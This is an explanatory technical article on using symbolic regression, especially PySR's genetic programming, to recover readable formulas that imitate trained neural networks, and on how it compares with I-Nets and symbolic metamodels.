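# Symbolic Regression as a Baseline for Recovering the Function a Neural Network Computes, and Its Limits Without the Training Data

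## What does it mean to recover the function a neural network computes?

Symbolic regression searches through combinations of variables, constants and arithmetic operations for a short formula that reproduces a set of outputs from their inputs. The data can be laboratory measurements or the recorded behaviour of a trained neural network. In the second case, the formula is an imitation of the network that a person can read. *SymTorch* (2026) describes a software package that replaces parts of a network with such formulas. In one of its tests, the formulas for a network that modelled interacting objects were known force laws of physics.

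Researchers also use symbolic regression as a baseline for other methods that turn networks into readable functions, running it on the same networks and comparing the results. The comparison only makes sense once it is clear what the methods should recover, and researchers have not always meant the same thing by "recovering the function".

### A network is already a formula

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers, which it computes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. After that, the weights and biases stay fixed and determine the output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried.

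The small networks that Marton, Lüdtke and Bartelt (2022), in *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks*, used for their experiments show what this looks like written out. The largest had 15 inputs, one hidden layer of 75 units and one output. Each hidden unit used the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The whole network is the formula

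$$\lambda(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{75} v_k \max(0,\; w_{k,1}x_1 + \dots + w_{k,15}x_{15} + c_k)$$

The network has 75 × 15 = 1,125 weights going into the hidden layer, 75 biases $c_k$, 75 weights $v_k$ going out and one final bias $b$, which makes 1,276 parameters.

This formula is fully known, and a computer can evaluate it almost instantly, but a person can learn very little by reading it. For example, when $x_3$ rises slightly, the output changes, per unit of $x_3$, by the sum of $v_k w_{k,3}$ over the hidden units whose value is currently above zero, and which units those are depends on all fifteen inputs. Larger networks are even harder to read. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

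Marton and colleagues had trained this network on data from a polynomial with 15 terms, none of degree above three. If a polynomial of that size also reproduces the network's outputs, a reader needs only 15 coefficients and the variables that go with each, and can see that, say, $x_3$ matters only in combination with $x_8$. There is no agreed definition of a readable formula, so they used the number of terms as a proxy for readability. They also warn that short polynomials suit only some networks, since image classifiers, for example, compute functions that are too strongly nonlinear.

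### Target, network and surrogate

Three functions are easy to confuse here. The *target function*, written $g^*$, is the mapping that the network's trainers wanted it to learn. The *network function* $\lambda$ is the mapping that the trained network actually computes. The *surrogate* $g$ is a simpler model fitted afterwards to imitate the network. In symbolic regression, the surrogate is a formula.

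A toy case shows how they come apart. Let the target be $x^2$, let the training examples all lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that training has produced a tiny network with two hidden units:

$$\lambda(x) = 0.5\max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 0.5)$$

Its graph consists of straight pieces that meet the parabola at 0, 0.5 and 1 and lie slightly above it in between. The straight line with the least squared error to the network's outputs on this interval is $g(x) = x - 0.125$.

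| $x$ | target $x^2$ | network $\lambda(x)$ | surrogate $x - 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.875 |

Between 0 and 1, the three functions never differ by more than 0.125. No training example constrained the network outside that interval, and there it diverges from the target. It returns 0 for every negative input, and at 2 it returns 2.5, while the target is 4. A method that returned $x^2$ would therefore recover the target but not the function the network computes.

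Whether someone wants the network's own function or the function underlying its training data depends on their purpose. A physicist might train a network on measurements in the hope of finding the law behind them. Someone checking a bank's credit model needs the network's own function, including its errors, because those errors affect applicants.

Researchers have used Interpretation Networks, or I-Nets, both to recover the target function a network was meant to learn and to recover the function it actually computes. An I-Net is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and outputs a readable function. Bartelt, Marton and Stuckenschmidt (2020), in *xRAI*, aimed to recover the target. They trained their I-Net by scoring its formulas against the target, and the resulting formulas were, on average, closer to it than the examined networks were. This is a good result for recovering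 the target, but a formula that corrects a network's mistakes cannot reveal them. Bartelt and colleagues note that the result is partly explained by an advantage the examined networks lacked, which is that the I-Net worked within a family of functions certain to contain the target.

By 2022 the aim had changed. Marton and colleagues scored each formula against the outputs of the network being examined, and they say they want to find what the network has learned, not what it should have learned. Symbolic regression on a network's recorded outputs has the same aim, so the two methods can be compared.

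### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is the closeness of a surrogate's outputs to the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *Accuracy* is the closeness of a model's outputs to the true answers. For networks that output a number, two measures are common. Mean absolute error is the average gap over $M$ inputs:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |\lambda(x_i) - g(x_i)|$$

It is in the units of the output, so an error of 0.05 is tiny if the outputs run into the hundreds and large if they all lie within 0.1 of each other. R-squared avoids this by comparing the squared gaps with the spread of the network's outputs around their mean $\bar\lambda$:

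$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\lambda(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (\lambda(x_i) - \bar\lambda)^2}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant equal to the mean, and a negative value means it does worse. Replacing $\lambda(x_i)$ with the true answers $y_i$ turns both formulas into measures of accuracy. For a classification network, fidelity is usually the share of inputs on which the network and the surrogate choose the same class.

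A claim to have recovered a network's function should state the inputs it covers, because the quality of the fit can depend on them. For the toy network and its straight line, the mean absolute error is 0.0625 and R-squared is 0.94 when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the error rises to 0.375 and R-squared falls to 0.14.

A low average error can also hide a wrong shape. In a one-variable test by Marton and colleagues, the network had learned its target almost perfectly. Symbolic regression returned $-0.506x$, with a mean absolute error of 0.0566, and the I-Net returned $3.1812x^4 - 3.1752x^3 - 0.0694$, with an error of 0.0220. Over the first three quarters of the interval from 0 to 1, the two formulas stay within 0.07 of each other. The I-Net's curve then turns, rising from its minimum of about −0.40 to about −0.06 at $x = 1$, while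 the straight line misses the turn and falls to −0.51. This was one arbitrarily chosen network, so it doesn't show which method is better in general.

A formula that closely matches a network may still predict the real data less accurately. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. This linear surrogate matched the network with an R-squared of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, while a linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. Eshbaugh argues that the surrogate left out the small part of the network's behaviour that gave it its advantage. That explains why the surrogate scored below the network. It probably scored below the direct linear model because it also copied the network's systematic errors. The example covers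 only one dataset and linear surrogates, and a richer formula might have kept more of the network's advantage. But that formula would still have described the network, and insurance costs only indirectly.

### Global and local explanation

A *local* explanation describes the network's behaviour at or near one input, and a *global* explanation describes it over a whole range of inputs. In the toy network, a local explanation at $x = 0.3$ is that the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of $x$. This is exactly right at that input but wrong above $x = 0.5$, where the slope is 1.5. The global surrogate has a slope of 1, which is a fair average but does not match the network's slope at any input.

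LIME, a local method, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near a single input, and that model may not hold for other inputs. Symbolic regression over the full range of inputs yields a global surrogate, as does an I-Net. Symbolic regression can also be used locally, and *SymTorch* includes an extension of LIME that uses formulas. *Methods Overview* defines global methods as ones that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset, so even a global explanation of the same network can change with the dataset.

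### What an investigator can reach

An investigator's methods depend on how much access the network's owner grants. With the least access, the investigator can only *query* the network, submitting inputs and recording outputs. This is enough to run symbolic regression if the investigator has suitable inputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor of an AI system should have at least this much access, partly because the owner can grant it without exposing proprietary algorithms or data.

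An investigator who also has the weights can run the network as often as they like, inspect its internals, and use methods that work from the weights, such as I-Nets. With or without the weights, an investigator may have the training data or only a description of them, such as the range of each variable or a list of sources.

The usual vocabulary blurs this separation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" for access to the weights and internal computations, and classes training data as "outside-the-box", along with source code and documentation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access. Someone described as having white-box access therefore may or may not have had the data, which makes a large difference when fitting a surrogate. The two-unit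 formula above gives the network's output for any $x$, but it doesn't show that the training examples stopped at 1.

Privacy is one reason the training data may be unavailable. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that uses 23 facts about a credit card client, including demographic details and payment history, to predict whether the client will default. A bank cannot simply give such records to an outside examiner. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold data. Cen and Alur list protecting trade secrets among the main reasons companies restrict what auditors may see.

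Training data can also be lost. In a letter to a US court, OpenAI (2025) stated that in July 2022 it had removed two collections of books it had used to train its language model GPT-3. It has since recovered them, but an owner who deletes the only copy cannot recover the data.

Developers often do not disclose what they used to train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers of large general-purpose models on openness, found them least open about training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

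The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five summaries and judged four adequate, but found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In late August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

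Those models are far too large for anyone to expect one short formula to represent them. For the small networks on which researchers compare symbolic regression with I-Nets, a useful description of the training data would only need to give the range and typical values of each variable and which variables tend to rise and fall together. Marton and colleagues note that methods that fit a surrogate to queried outputs need the training data "or at least knowledge of its distribution".

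## How does symbolic regression search for a formula that matches a network?

To run symbolic regression on a network, a user first records the network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs. The user then decides which mathematical operations a formula may contain and gives these, along with the inputs and outputs, to a search program. The program returns a list of formulas of different lengths, and the user picks one.

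Suppose a trained network has two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, each between 0 and 1, and computes roughly $x_0x_1 + 0.5x_0$. Training has left small ripples in the output, which follow no simple pattern and have a mean square of 0.001.

### Recording what the network does

The user first needs a query distribution. For the example, 1,000 points spread evenly over the unit square are plenty. *SymTorch* records the inputs and outputs of a network, or of one part of it, while the network runs on data the user supplies. If there are several outputs, it searches for a separate formula for each.

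Unlike a table of laboratory measurements, a table recorded from a network has no measurement noise, because the same input always gives the same output. The user can also make the table as long as they like. In one of the *SymTorch* tests, the networks learned from only ten data points and a training penalty for violating a known differential equation. The trained networks could then generate as many more points as the search needed. The search recovered the exact solutions for all three systems: a heat equation, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator.

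*SymTorch* runs the search with PySR, Miles Cranmer's open-source symbolic regression program. According to PySR's *API Reference*, the default operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and users must add functions such as sine or the exponential themselves. The chosen operations determine which formulas the search can return. With only addition, multiplication and constants, for example, every result is a polynomial. Users can also narrow the search with rules, such as forbidding a cosine inside another cosine. PySR's *Features and Options* recommends limiting exponents to a single variable or constant to make formulas more readable.

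### Balancing error against length

The operations, variables and constants together define a search space $\mathcal{F}$, which contains every formula that anyone could build from them. The task is to find

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \left[ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(\lambda(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2 + \rho\, C(g) \right]$$

The first term is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's output and the formula's over the $M$ query points. In the second term, $C(g)$ is the formula's complexity and $\rho$ sets the strength of the parsimony penalty.

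Complexity is easiest to count on an expression tree. In the tree for $x_0x_1 + 0.5x_0$, a plus sign sits at the top with two multiplication signs below it. Under those sit the leaves $x_0$, $x_1$, 0.5 and $x_0$. That makes seven nodes, so the complexity is 7. The same function also has a shorter tree, $x_0(x_1 + 0.5)$, with five nodes. Here are five candidates for the example network, the last of them an invented longer formula that follows a few of the ripples:

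| Formula | Complexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 1 | 0.029 |
| $x_0x_1$ | 3 | 0.084 |
| $x_0(x_1 + 0.5)$ | 5 | 0.001 |
| $x_0x_1 + 0.5x_0$ | 7 | 0.001 |
| longer formula | 11 | 0.0009 |

The missing term $0.5x_0$ adds 0.083 to the mean squared error of the formula $x_0x_1$, and the ripples add 0.001. The formula $x_0$ has a lower error because the network's output, averaged over all values of $x_1$, is $x_0$.

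The best formula depends on $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.01$, $x_0$ has the lowest total, 0.039 against 0.051 for the five-node formula. At 0.001, the five-node formula has the lowest total, and at 0.00001 the eleven-node formula does. Any value between about 0.00002 and 0.007 selects the five-node formula, which is the sensible answer here, but nobody can know that range before running the search. PySR therefore keeps a Pareto front, the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity, and leaves the choice among these formulas until the search ends.

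### Why programs do not check every formula

With two variables, one kind of constant and the four arithmetic operations, there are 36 possible trees with three nodes and 864 with five, few enough for a computer to try almost instantly. There are about 31 million with eleven nodes and about $10^{22}$ with 29, the largest size possible under PySR's default limit of 30. At a billion trees per second, checking all the 29-node trees would take around 300,000 years, and each additional input increases the count. Many of these trees represent the same function, which reduces the work a little. But the search also has to find a value for every constant in a tree, a difficulty that *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) stresses.

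A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, but probably no method can always do so quickly. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that a fast algorithm for symbolic regression would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for all of those problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

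The proof starts from the unbounded subset sum problem, which was already known to be hard. Given some whole numbers and a target, the problem is to decide whether the numbers can add up to exactly the target when each can be used any number of times. For example, 6, 10 and 15 add up to 31 when each is used once, but no combination of them adds up to 29.

Virgolin and Pissis turn any such puzzle into a symbolic regression problem. They allow only addition and the variables, so every formula is a sum such as $x_1 + x_1 + x_3$. The only data point has the puzzle's numbers as inputs and the target as output. For the puzzle above, the inputs are 6, 10 and 15 and the output is 31, which $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ fits exactly. If the output were 29, no allowed formula would have zero error. An algorithm that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

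Virgolin and Pissis's argument also holds when formulas can include constants. A free constant lets anyone fit a single data point, so they add a second point whose inputs and output are all zero. Any formula that fits this second point must have a constant of zero, which brings back the original puzzle. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later reached the same conclusion by representing the whole space of expressions as a graph and relating the search to a hard problem about finding trees in graphs.

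Many useful searches succeed despite this result, especially when a short formula fits well. The result concerns the worst case, and the instances in the proof look nothing like a table of network outputs. The proof sets no limit on a formula's length and includes no parsimony penalty. It also requires the best formula, while someone explaining a network would usually settle for a good one.

The result explains why existing programs come in two kinds. According to Virgolin and Pissis, some guarantee the best formula but only within a small part of the search space, and the rest search widely without a guarantee. PySR is of the second kind. When such a program returns a poor formula for a network, there may be no good short formula, or the search may have missed it, and we can't tell which from the program's output alone.

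### Genetic programming, as PySR does it

Genetic programming, which John Koza pioneered around 1990, is modeled on natural selection. A program starts with a population of random expression trees, then repeatedly makes altered copies of the better ones and discards others. PySR uses this loop with several refinements.

By default, PySR runs 31 populations of 27 formulas each. To choose a formula to alter, it holds a tournament in which it draws 15 formulas at random from one population and takes the best with probability 0.982. Otherwise it usually takes the second best. Occasionally passing over the best formula helps keep one early leader from dominating the population.

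In a tournament, PySR compares formulas by their error but marks down those at levels of complexity where it already holds many formulas. It does this instead of relying on the fixed penalty $\rho$, which is zero by default. This keeps both short and long formulas in the search, so PySR builds up good candidates at every length.

PySR then alters a copy of the winner. A *mutation* changes one tree, for example by adding or deleting a node, swapping one operation or variable for another, or nudging a constant. A *crossover* exchanges parts of two trees. In the example, suppose the tournament winner is $x_0x_1$. A mutation could add a constant to $x_1$, giving $x_0(x_1 + c)$, which has the right structure but an arbitrary value for $c$. A crossover with the formula $x_1 + 0.3$ could replace the leaf $x_1$ with that whole formula, giving $x_0(x_1 + 0.3)$, which has the same structure.

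PySR uses simulated annealing to decide whether the new formula enters the population. It always accepts an improvement, apart from the adjustment for crowded lengths, and sometimes accepts a worse formula, with a probability that starts high in each round and then falls. This lets the search move through bad formulas on the way to good ones. In the example, a search that starts from $x_0$ has to do this if it passes through $x_0x_1$, which has almost three times the error of $x_0$. An accepted formula replaces the oldest one in the population, however good the old one is.

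Random changes to $c$ would take a long time to bring it to 0.5, so from time to time PySR holds a tree's structure fixed and runs a standard numerical optimiser on its constants. For $x_0(x_1 + c)$, the optimiser quickly finds a value near 0.5, and the error falls to 0.001. PySR also simplifies trees, but only by a few simple rules, so it will not normally reduce a seven-node version of the answer to the five-node version, which the search has to find separately.

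After a set number of these cycles (380 by default), PySR compares its populations with the *hall of fame*, its running list of the best formula at each complexity. Copies from the hall of fame then replace about 6% of each population. Formulas also move directly between populations, but much less often. PySR repeats this round 100 times by default, producing a few million candidate formulas, a tiny fraction of the $10^{22}$ trees of 29 nodes. PySR's documentation recommends setting a large number of rounds and stopping when the formulas look good enough.

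These defaults have changed recently. PySR's *Migrating from v1 to v2* states that version 2 turns annealing on, raises the crossover probability from 0.0259 to 0.2, and adjusts the likelihood of each mutation during the search according to how often it has worked. For tables of more than 1,000 rows, it also evaluates candidates on small random batches, but still checks hall of fame entries on the full table. SymbolicRegression.jl's *Migrating from v1 to v2*, the guide for PySR's search engine, states that the same code will now give different results. Even within one version, two runs can differ unless the user fixes the random seed and turns off parallel processing. Anyone who reports a PySR baseline should state the version and settings, and preferably give the results of several runs.

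### Picking one formula from the list

PySR ranks the formulas on its final list by a *score*, which measures how much each one improves on the next simpler one. If a formula with complexity $C_k$ has error $L_k$, and the formula before it on the list has complexity $C_{k-1}$ and error $L_{k-1}$, the score is

$$s_k = \frac{\ln L_{k-1} - \ln L_k}{C_k - C_{k-1}}$$

This is the drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. Because of the logarithm, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001.

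Suppose that early in the search the list contains only $x_0x_1$, $x_0x_1 + 0.5x_0$ and the eleven-node formula. The second scores $(\ln 0.084 - \ln 0.001)/4$, about 1.11, and the third scores $(\ln 0.001 - \ln 0.0009)/4$, about 0.03. The obvious choice is $x_0x_1 + 0.5x_0$, because its four extra nodes greatly improve the fit and adding four more barely helps.

A longer search finds $x_0$, which is both simpler and more accurate than $x_0x_1$, and $x_0(x_1 + 0.5)$, which is equivalent to the seven-node formula but has only five nodes. The Pareto front is now $x_0$, the five-node formula and the eleven-node formula. The five-node formula scores 0.84, and the eleven-node formula about 0.02. The winning function is the same as before, but its score is down from 1.11 because the formula before it on the front is now more accurate. Scores are therefore useful for comparing formulas on one list,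 but nearly meaningless across lists.

According to the PySR reference, the program by default selects the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest error on the list. In the example, the lowest error is 0.0009, so the cut-off is 0.00135. This removes $x_0$, and PySR selects the five-node formula. Users can instead choose the highest score with no cut-off, or the lowest error, which here belongs to the eleven-node formula. The version 2 migration guide mentions no change to this rule.

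The cut-off can cause trouble when the data come from a network. In laboratory data, a formula that follows every wiggle is fitting noise. A network's ripples are part of its function, so a longer formula can keep reducing the error by following more of them. If the eleven-node formula reached an error of 0.0005, the cut-off would fall to 0.00075, and PySR would rule out the five-node formula and return the longer one. The longer formula would be slightly more faithful to the network, but a user who accepted it without reading the whole list would miss the shorter one that explains almost everything.

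### Other ways to search

Genetic programming is the oldest of the widely used approaches and still among the strongest. Some other methods make the search easy by restricting the formula to a weighted sum of terms from a large library, which might include $x_0^2$ or $\sin x_1$. They fit the weights in a way that pushes most of them to zero. This is fast and repeatable, but it fails when the right term is not in the library. Others search exhaustively, but only among formulas of a restricted shape.

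Neural networks can also guide the search. Virgolin and Pissis describe a method in which a network proposes formulas one symbol at a time and learns by trial and error to propose better-fitting ones. AI Feynman fits a network to the data and tests it for regularities, such as whether the output depends only on the difference between two inputs. Each regularity it finds allows it to split the problem into smaller ones. Someone explaining an existing network could run such tests on it directly.

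*Pretrained transformers* are neural networks of the type used in today's language models. Developers train them on millions of synthetic formulas, each paired with a table of points computed from it, until they can predict a formula from its table. They can then propose a formula for a new table directly, without a long search.

However, a transformer's success depends on how closely the new table resembles its training tables. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer et al., 2025) compared five pretrained methods with PySR on 144 known formulas from SRBench, a standard benchmark. Each method received 255 points per formula and succeeded if its answer matched the true formula up to a constant. PySR recovered just over 45% of the formulas. The best transformer recovered 31% when the points came from its pretraining input range, fewer when they covered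 only a small part of that range, and fewer still when they lay outside it. Two of the transformers recovered almost nothing in any setting.

The electric force on a charge, $F = qE$, shows how a transformer's answers can degrade outside its pretraining range. One transformer returned $0.998qE$ on points from that range and $1.02qE + 0.014q - 0.039E$ on points outside it. The second formula still fits its points well, but it contains two terms that are not in the true formula. A user could rescale the inputs to fit the pretraining range, but shifting them would add constants throughout the formula, making it longer and harder to find.

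Most networks have no exact short formula to recover, so accuracy also matters when explaining a network. The transformer in the $F = qE$ example recovered almost none of the benchmark formulas, but it was the most accurate of the pretrained transformers and stayed accurate outside its pretraining range. PySR was also accurate in every setting. On this evidence, PySR is the safer baseline, although a transformer may be useful where speed matters more than the form of the formula.

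Newer pretrained models may change this. *Func-JEPA* (Moreno Arcas, 2026) pretrained a network on the text of two million functions so that functions with similar values and slopes get similar internal representations. A second network maps 64 sampled values of an unknown function to the same kind of representation, and a decoder turns that into a formula. The system recovered exact formulas from noisy samples more often than the methods the paper compared it with. It handles only functions of one variable, so it cannot yet be used on the two-input example.

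Another approach trains a network whose units compute operations such as multiplication or sine. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so a user can read a formula from the few connections that remain. Voigt and colleagues tested a hybrid that adds a tree search to a pretrained transformer, and found that its recovery rate also dropped outside the pretraining range. Other hybrids use a neural network to supply the starting population for genetic programming. PySR allows a simple version of this by letting users supply their own starting guesses.

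### Symbolic metamodels

Genetic programming changes a formula's structure in discrete steps, so it cannot move gradually from a sine to an exponential. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, made the search continuous. They designed their method for trained models that an investigator can only query, and they call the surrogate a metamodel, meaning a model of a model.

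The method rests on a theorem by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. It states that any continuous function of several variables on the unit cube is a combination of continuous functions of one variable and addition:

$$g(x_1, \dots, x_d) = \sum_{i=0}^{2d} g_i^{\text{out}}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}^{\text{in}}(x_j)\right)$$

This reduces the problem to finding one-variable functions. The full expression is expensive to fit, so in practice Alaa and van der Schaar use only the inner sum and add functions of the products of pairs of inputs:

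$$g(x) = \sum_{j} G(x_j;\, \theta_j) + \sum_{i<j} G(x_i x_j;\, \theta_{ij})$$

Each $G$ is a *Meijer G-function*, a very general function that the Dutch mathematician Cornelis Meijer introduced. Its definition is an integral along a path $\mathcal{L}$ in the complex plane:

$$G(x;\, a, b) = \frac{1}{2\pi i}\int_{\mathcal{L}} \frac{N(s)}{D(s)}\; x^s\, ds$$

The numerator and the denominator are both products:

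$$N(s) = \prod_{j \le n}\Gamma(1 - a_j + s)\prod_{j \le m}\Gamma(b_j - s), \qquad D(s) = \prod_{n < j \le p}\Gamma(a_j - s)\prod_{m < j \le q}\Gamma(1 - b_j + s)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The user fixes the whole numbers $m$, $n$, $p$ and $q$, and the method adjusts $a_1, \dots, a_p$ and $b_1, \dots, b_q$, which together make up $\theta$. With suitable settings, the integral equals $x$, $e^{-x}$, $\log(1 + x)$, a cosine, an arctangent or many other functions. Gradual changes to $\theta$ move it from one such function towards another.

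Fitting then works much like training a neural network. The algorithm draws query points uniformly from the unit cube, records the model's outputs, and adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent to minimize the squared error. If the result does not reduce to an expression of the permitted kind, the algorithm tries small random changes to the parameters. If those fail, it falls back on a polynomial approximation.

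Alaa and van der Schaar compared their metamodels with formulas from gplearn, a Python library for genetic programming that also supplied the baseline in the I-Net tests. The first test used four known functions of one variable, $e^{-3x}$, $x/(x+1)^2$, $\sin x$ and a Bessel function, which is an oscillating function common in physics. The metamodels reached an R-squared of 0.999 on all four. The gplearn formulas scored 0.970, 0.981 and 0.998 on the first three and 0.116 on the Bessel function. Bessel functions are special cases of the Meijer G-function, which the metamodels are built from, so that comparison favored the metamodels. In a second test, on networks with ten inputs, the metamodels also ranked the importance of the inputs more accurately than gplearn's formulas did.

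In their published summary (2019), the NeurIPS reviewers liked the approach but questioned its limited evaluation and whether its formulas deserve to be called interpretable. Both doubts turned out to be reasonable. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, point out that gradient descent almost never stops exactly at parameters where a Meijer G-function equals a familiar function, so the user is left with an integral that has no simpler form. They also note that a sum of this kind cannot represent the product of three inputs, $x_1x_2x_3$.

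*Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces an intermediate method, Symbolic Pursuit, which applies each G-function to a weighted sum of all the inputs and adds the resulting terms one at a time. This form can represent $x_1x_2$, although Abroshan and colleagues claim it cannot, because $x_1x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12x_1^2 - \tfrac12x_2^2$ and each term is a function of a weighted sum. But few readers would recognize a product in that expression, so the objection still holds in practice.

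Abroshan and colleagues gave up the G-function in favour of five simple families: cubics, exponentials, sines, logarithms and a type of fraction. Their formulas are trees of fixed depth, in which each connection carries one of these functions. Genetic programming chooses the connections and the family for each, and gradient descent fits the parameters. A term that counts connections can penalise large trees. They tested the method on four functions of two variables, with these average R-squared values:

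| Function | 2019 metamodel | Symbolic Pursuit | gplearn | Primitive functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-3x_0 + x_1}$ | 0.273 | 0.958 | 0.658 | 0.996 |
| $\sin(x_0x_1)$ | −2.039 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| $x_0x_1/(x_0^2 + x_1)$ | −5.461 | 0.878 | 0.256 | 0.895 |
| $\text{sinc}(x_0^2 + x_1)$ | −0.263 | 0.937 | 0.886 | 0.952 |

The 2019 metamodel did worse than a constant on three of the four examples. Its restricted form explains only part of this. With inputs spread evenly over the unit square, a function of $x_0$ plus a function of $x_1$ can reach an R-squared of 0.93 on the first example, far above the 0.273 in the table. Probably gradient descent got stuck, or the metamodel was tuned less than the method it was compared with. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2023 paper includes a comparison with PySR, so these figures are weak evidence of how a metamodel would do against the strongest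 genetic programming.

A high R-squared also did not guarantee the right formula. For $e^{-3x_0 + x_1}$, the primitive-function method returned the following formula, shown here with rounded constants:

$$g(x) = 0.85\,e^{A + B}, \qquad A = -2.44\sin(1.37x_0 - 0.03), \qquad B = \frac{0.68\,x_1}{0.02\,x_1^2 + 0.2\,x_1 + 0.43}$$

Abroshan and colleagues count this as correctly identifying the functional form, and the outer exponential is right. But its exponent has a sine and a fraction in place of $-3x_0 + x_1$. The fit is so good because these curves are almost straight over a short interval. Someone who took the formula literally would wrongly conclude that the function oscillates in $x_0$.

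The method also worked on a real model, a neural network trained on data about yachts. The surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R-squared of 0.993, compared with 0.978 for Symbolic Pursuit. The method took 45 minutes on a personal computer, while Symbolic Pursuit took 215 minutes, largely because each evaluation of the Meijer G-functions it uses takes one to four seconds.

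## Why is symbolic regression used as a baseline, and what makes the comparison fair?

Marton and colleagues chose symbolic regression as the only baseline when they tested I-Nets in 2022. The choice of baseline matters because almost any new method looks good next to a weak one. Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018), in *Where are we now?*, observed that the field had no standard set of algorithms to test new methods against, so researchers picked their own and left reviewers and readers to judge the choice.

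### Reasons for the choice

Symbolic regression only needs to query a model, so it works on neural networks of any architecture and on other kinds of models. An I-Net only works on networks with the same architecture as those it was trained on.

Symbolic regression and I-Nets both return a formula for the whole range of inputs, so researchers can compare fidelity and length directly. A referee asked Marton and colleagues to compare I-Nets with LIME and with SHAP, a method that splits a single prediction into contributions from each input. They replied that an experimental comparison was impossible because both methods explain single predictions. That slightly overstates the problem, since one could fit a LIME model at each of many inputs and measure how well the collection matches the network. But this would produce hundreds of small models, with no single formula to compare with the I-Net's.

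Symbolic regression also lets the user limit the length of the formula and the operations in it. Marton and colleagues left symbolic metamodels out of their tests partly because they could not restrict the formulas, which were usually very complex. They also found that the official code did not give reasonable results on regression problems. Another reason to use symbolic regression is that good free software exists for it. gplearn, PySR and Operon, a fast genetic programming system written in C++, are all open source and run from Python.

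### Other possible yardsticks

A linear model fitted to the network's outputs takes little time to compute and sets a minimum fit for symbolic regression to beat. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear surrogate matched the network with an R-squared of 0.92, so a complicated formula that reached 0.93 would have added very little.

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to single inputs and returns one constant for each path through the tests. It is the right baseline for a method that outputs trees. Trees suit networks that classify or whose output jumps at thresholds, but they handle smooth functions badly. To match $x_0 + x_1$ within 0.05 everywhere on the unit square, a tree needs at least 400 constants, while the formula has three nodes.

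Sparse linear regression is a stronger baseline when the surrogate is a polynomial. It lists every term up to a given degree, then looks for a few that together fit the queried outputs. With terms up to degree three, there are 56 candidates for 5 inputs, 286 for 10 and 816 for 15, and a fit typically takes seconds. The networks in the I-Net tests had learned polynomials with 5 to 15 of these terms, so this method would have been an obvious baseline, but Marton and colleagues did not include it. The method becomes unwieldy with many inputs, since 100 inputs give 176,851 candidate terms, and it can only return terms that are on the list.

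### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should state which of these each method receives: queries, weights, training data, or a description of the data. Symbolic regression usually gets query points from the training distribution, which makes its results look better than they would be in cases where nobody knows the distribution. This matters if the new method is meant for those cases. An I-Net also has prior knowledge, because it learns from thousands of networks trained on one family of functions. If the test networks come from the same family, the I-Net has an advantage that it may not have on networks encountered in practice.

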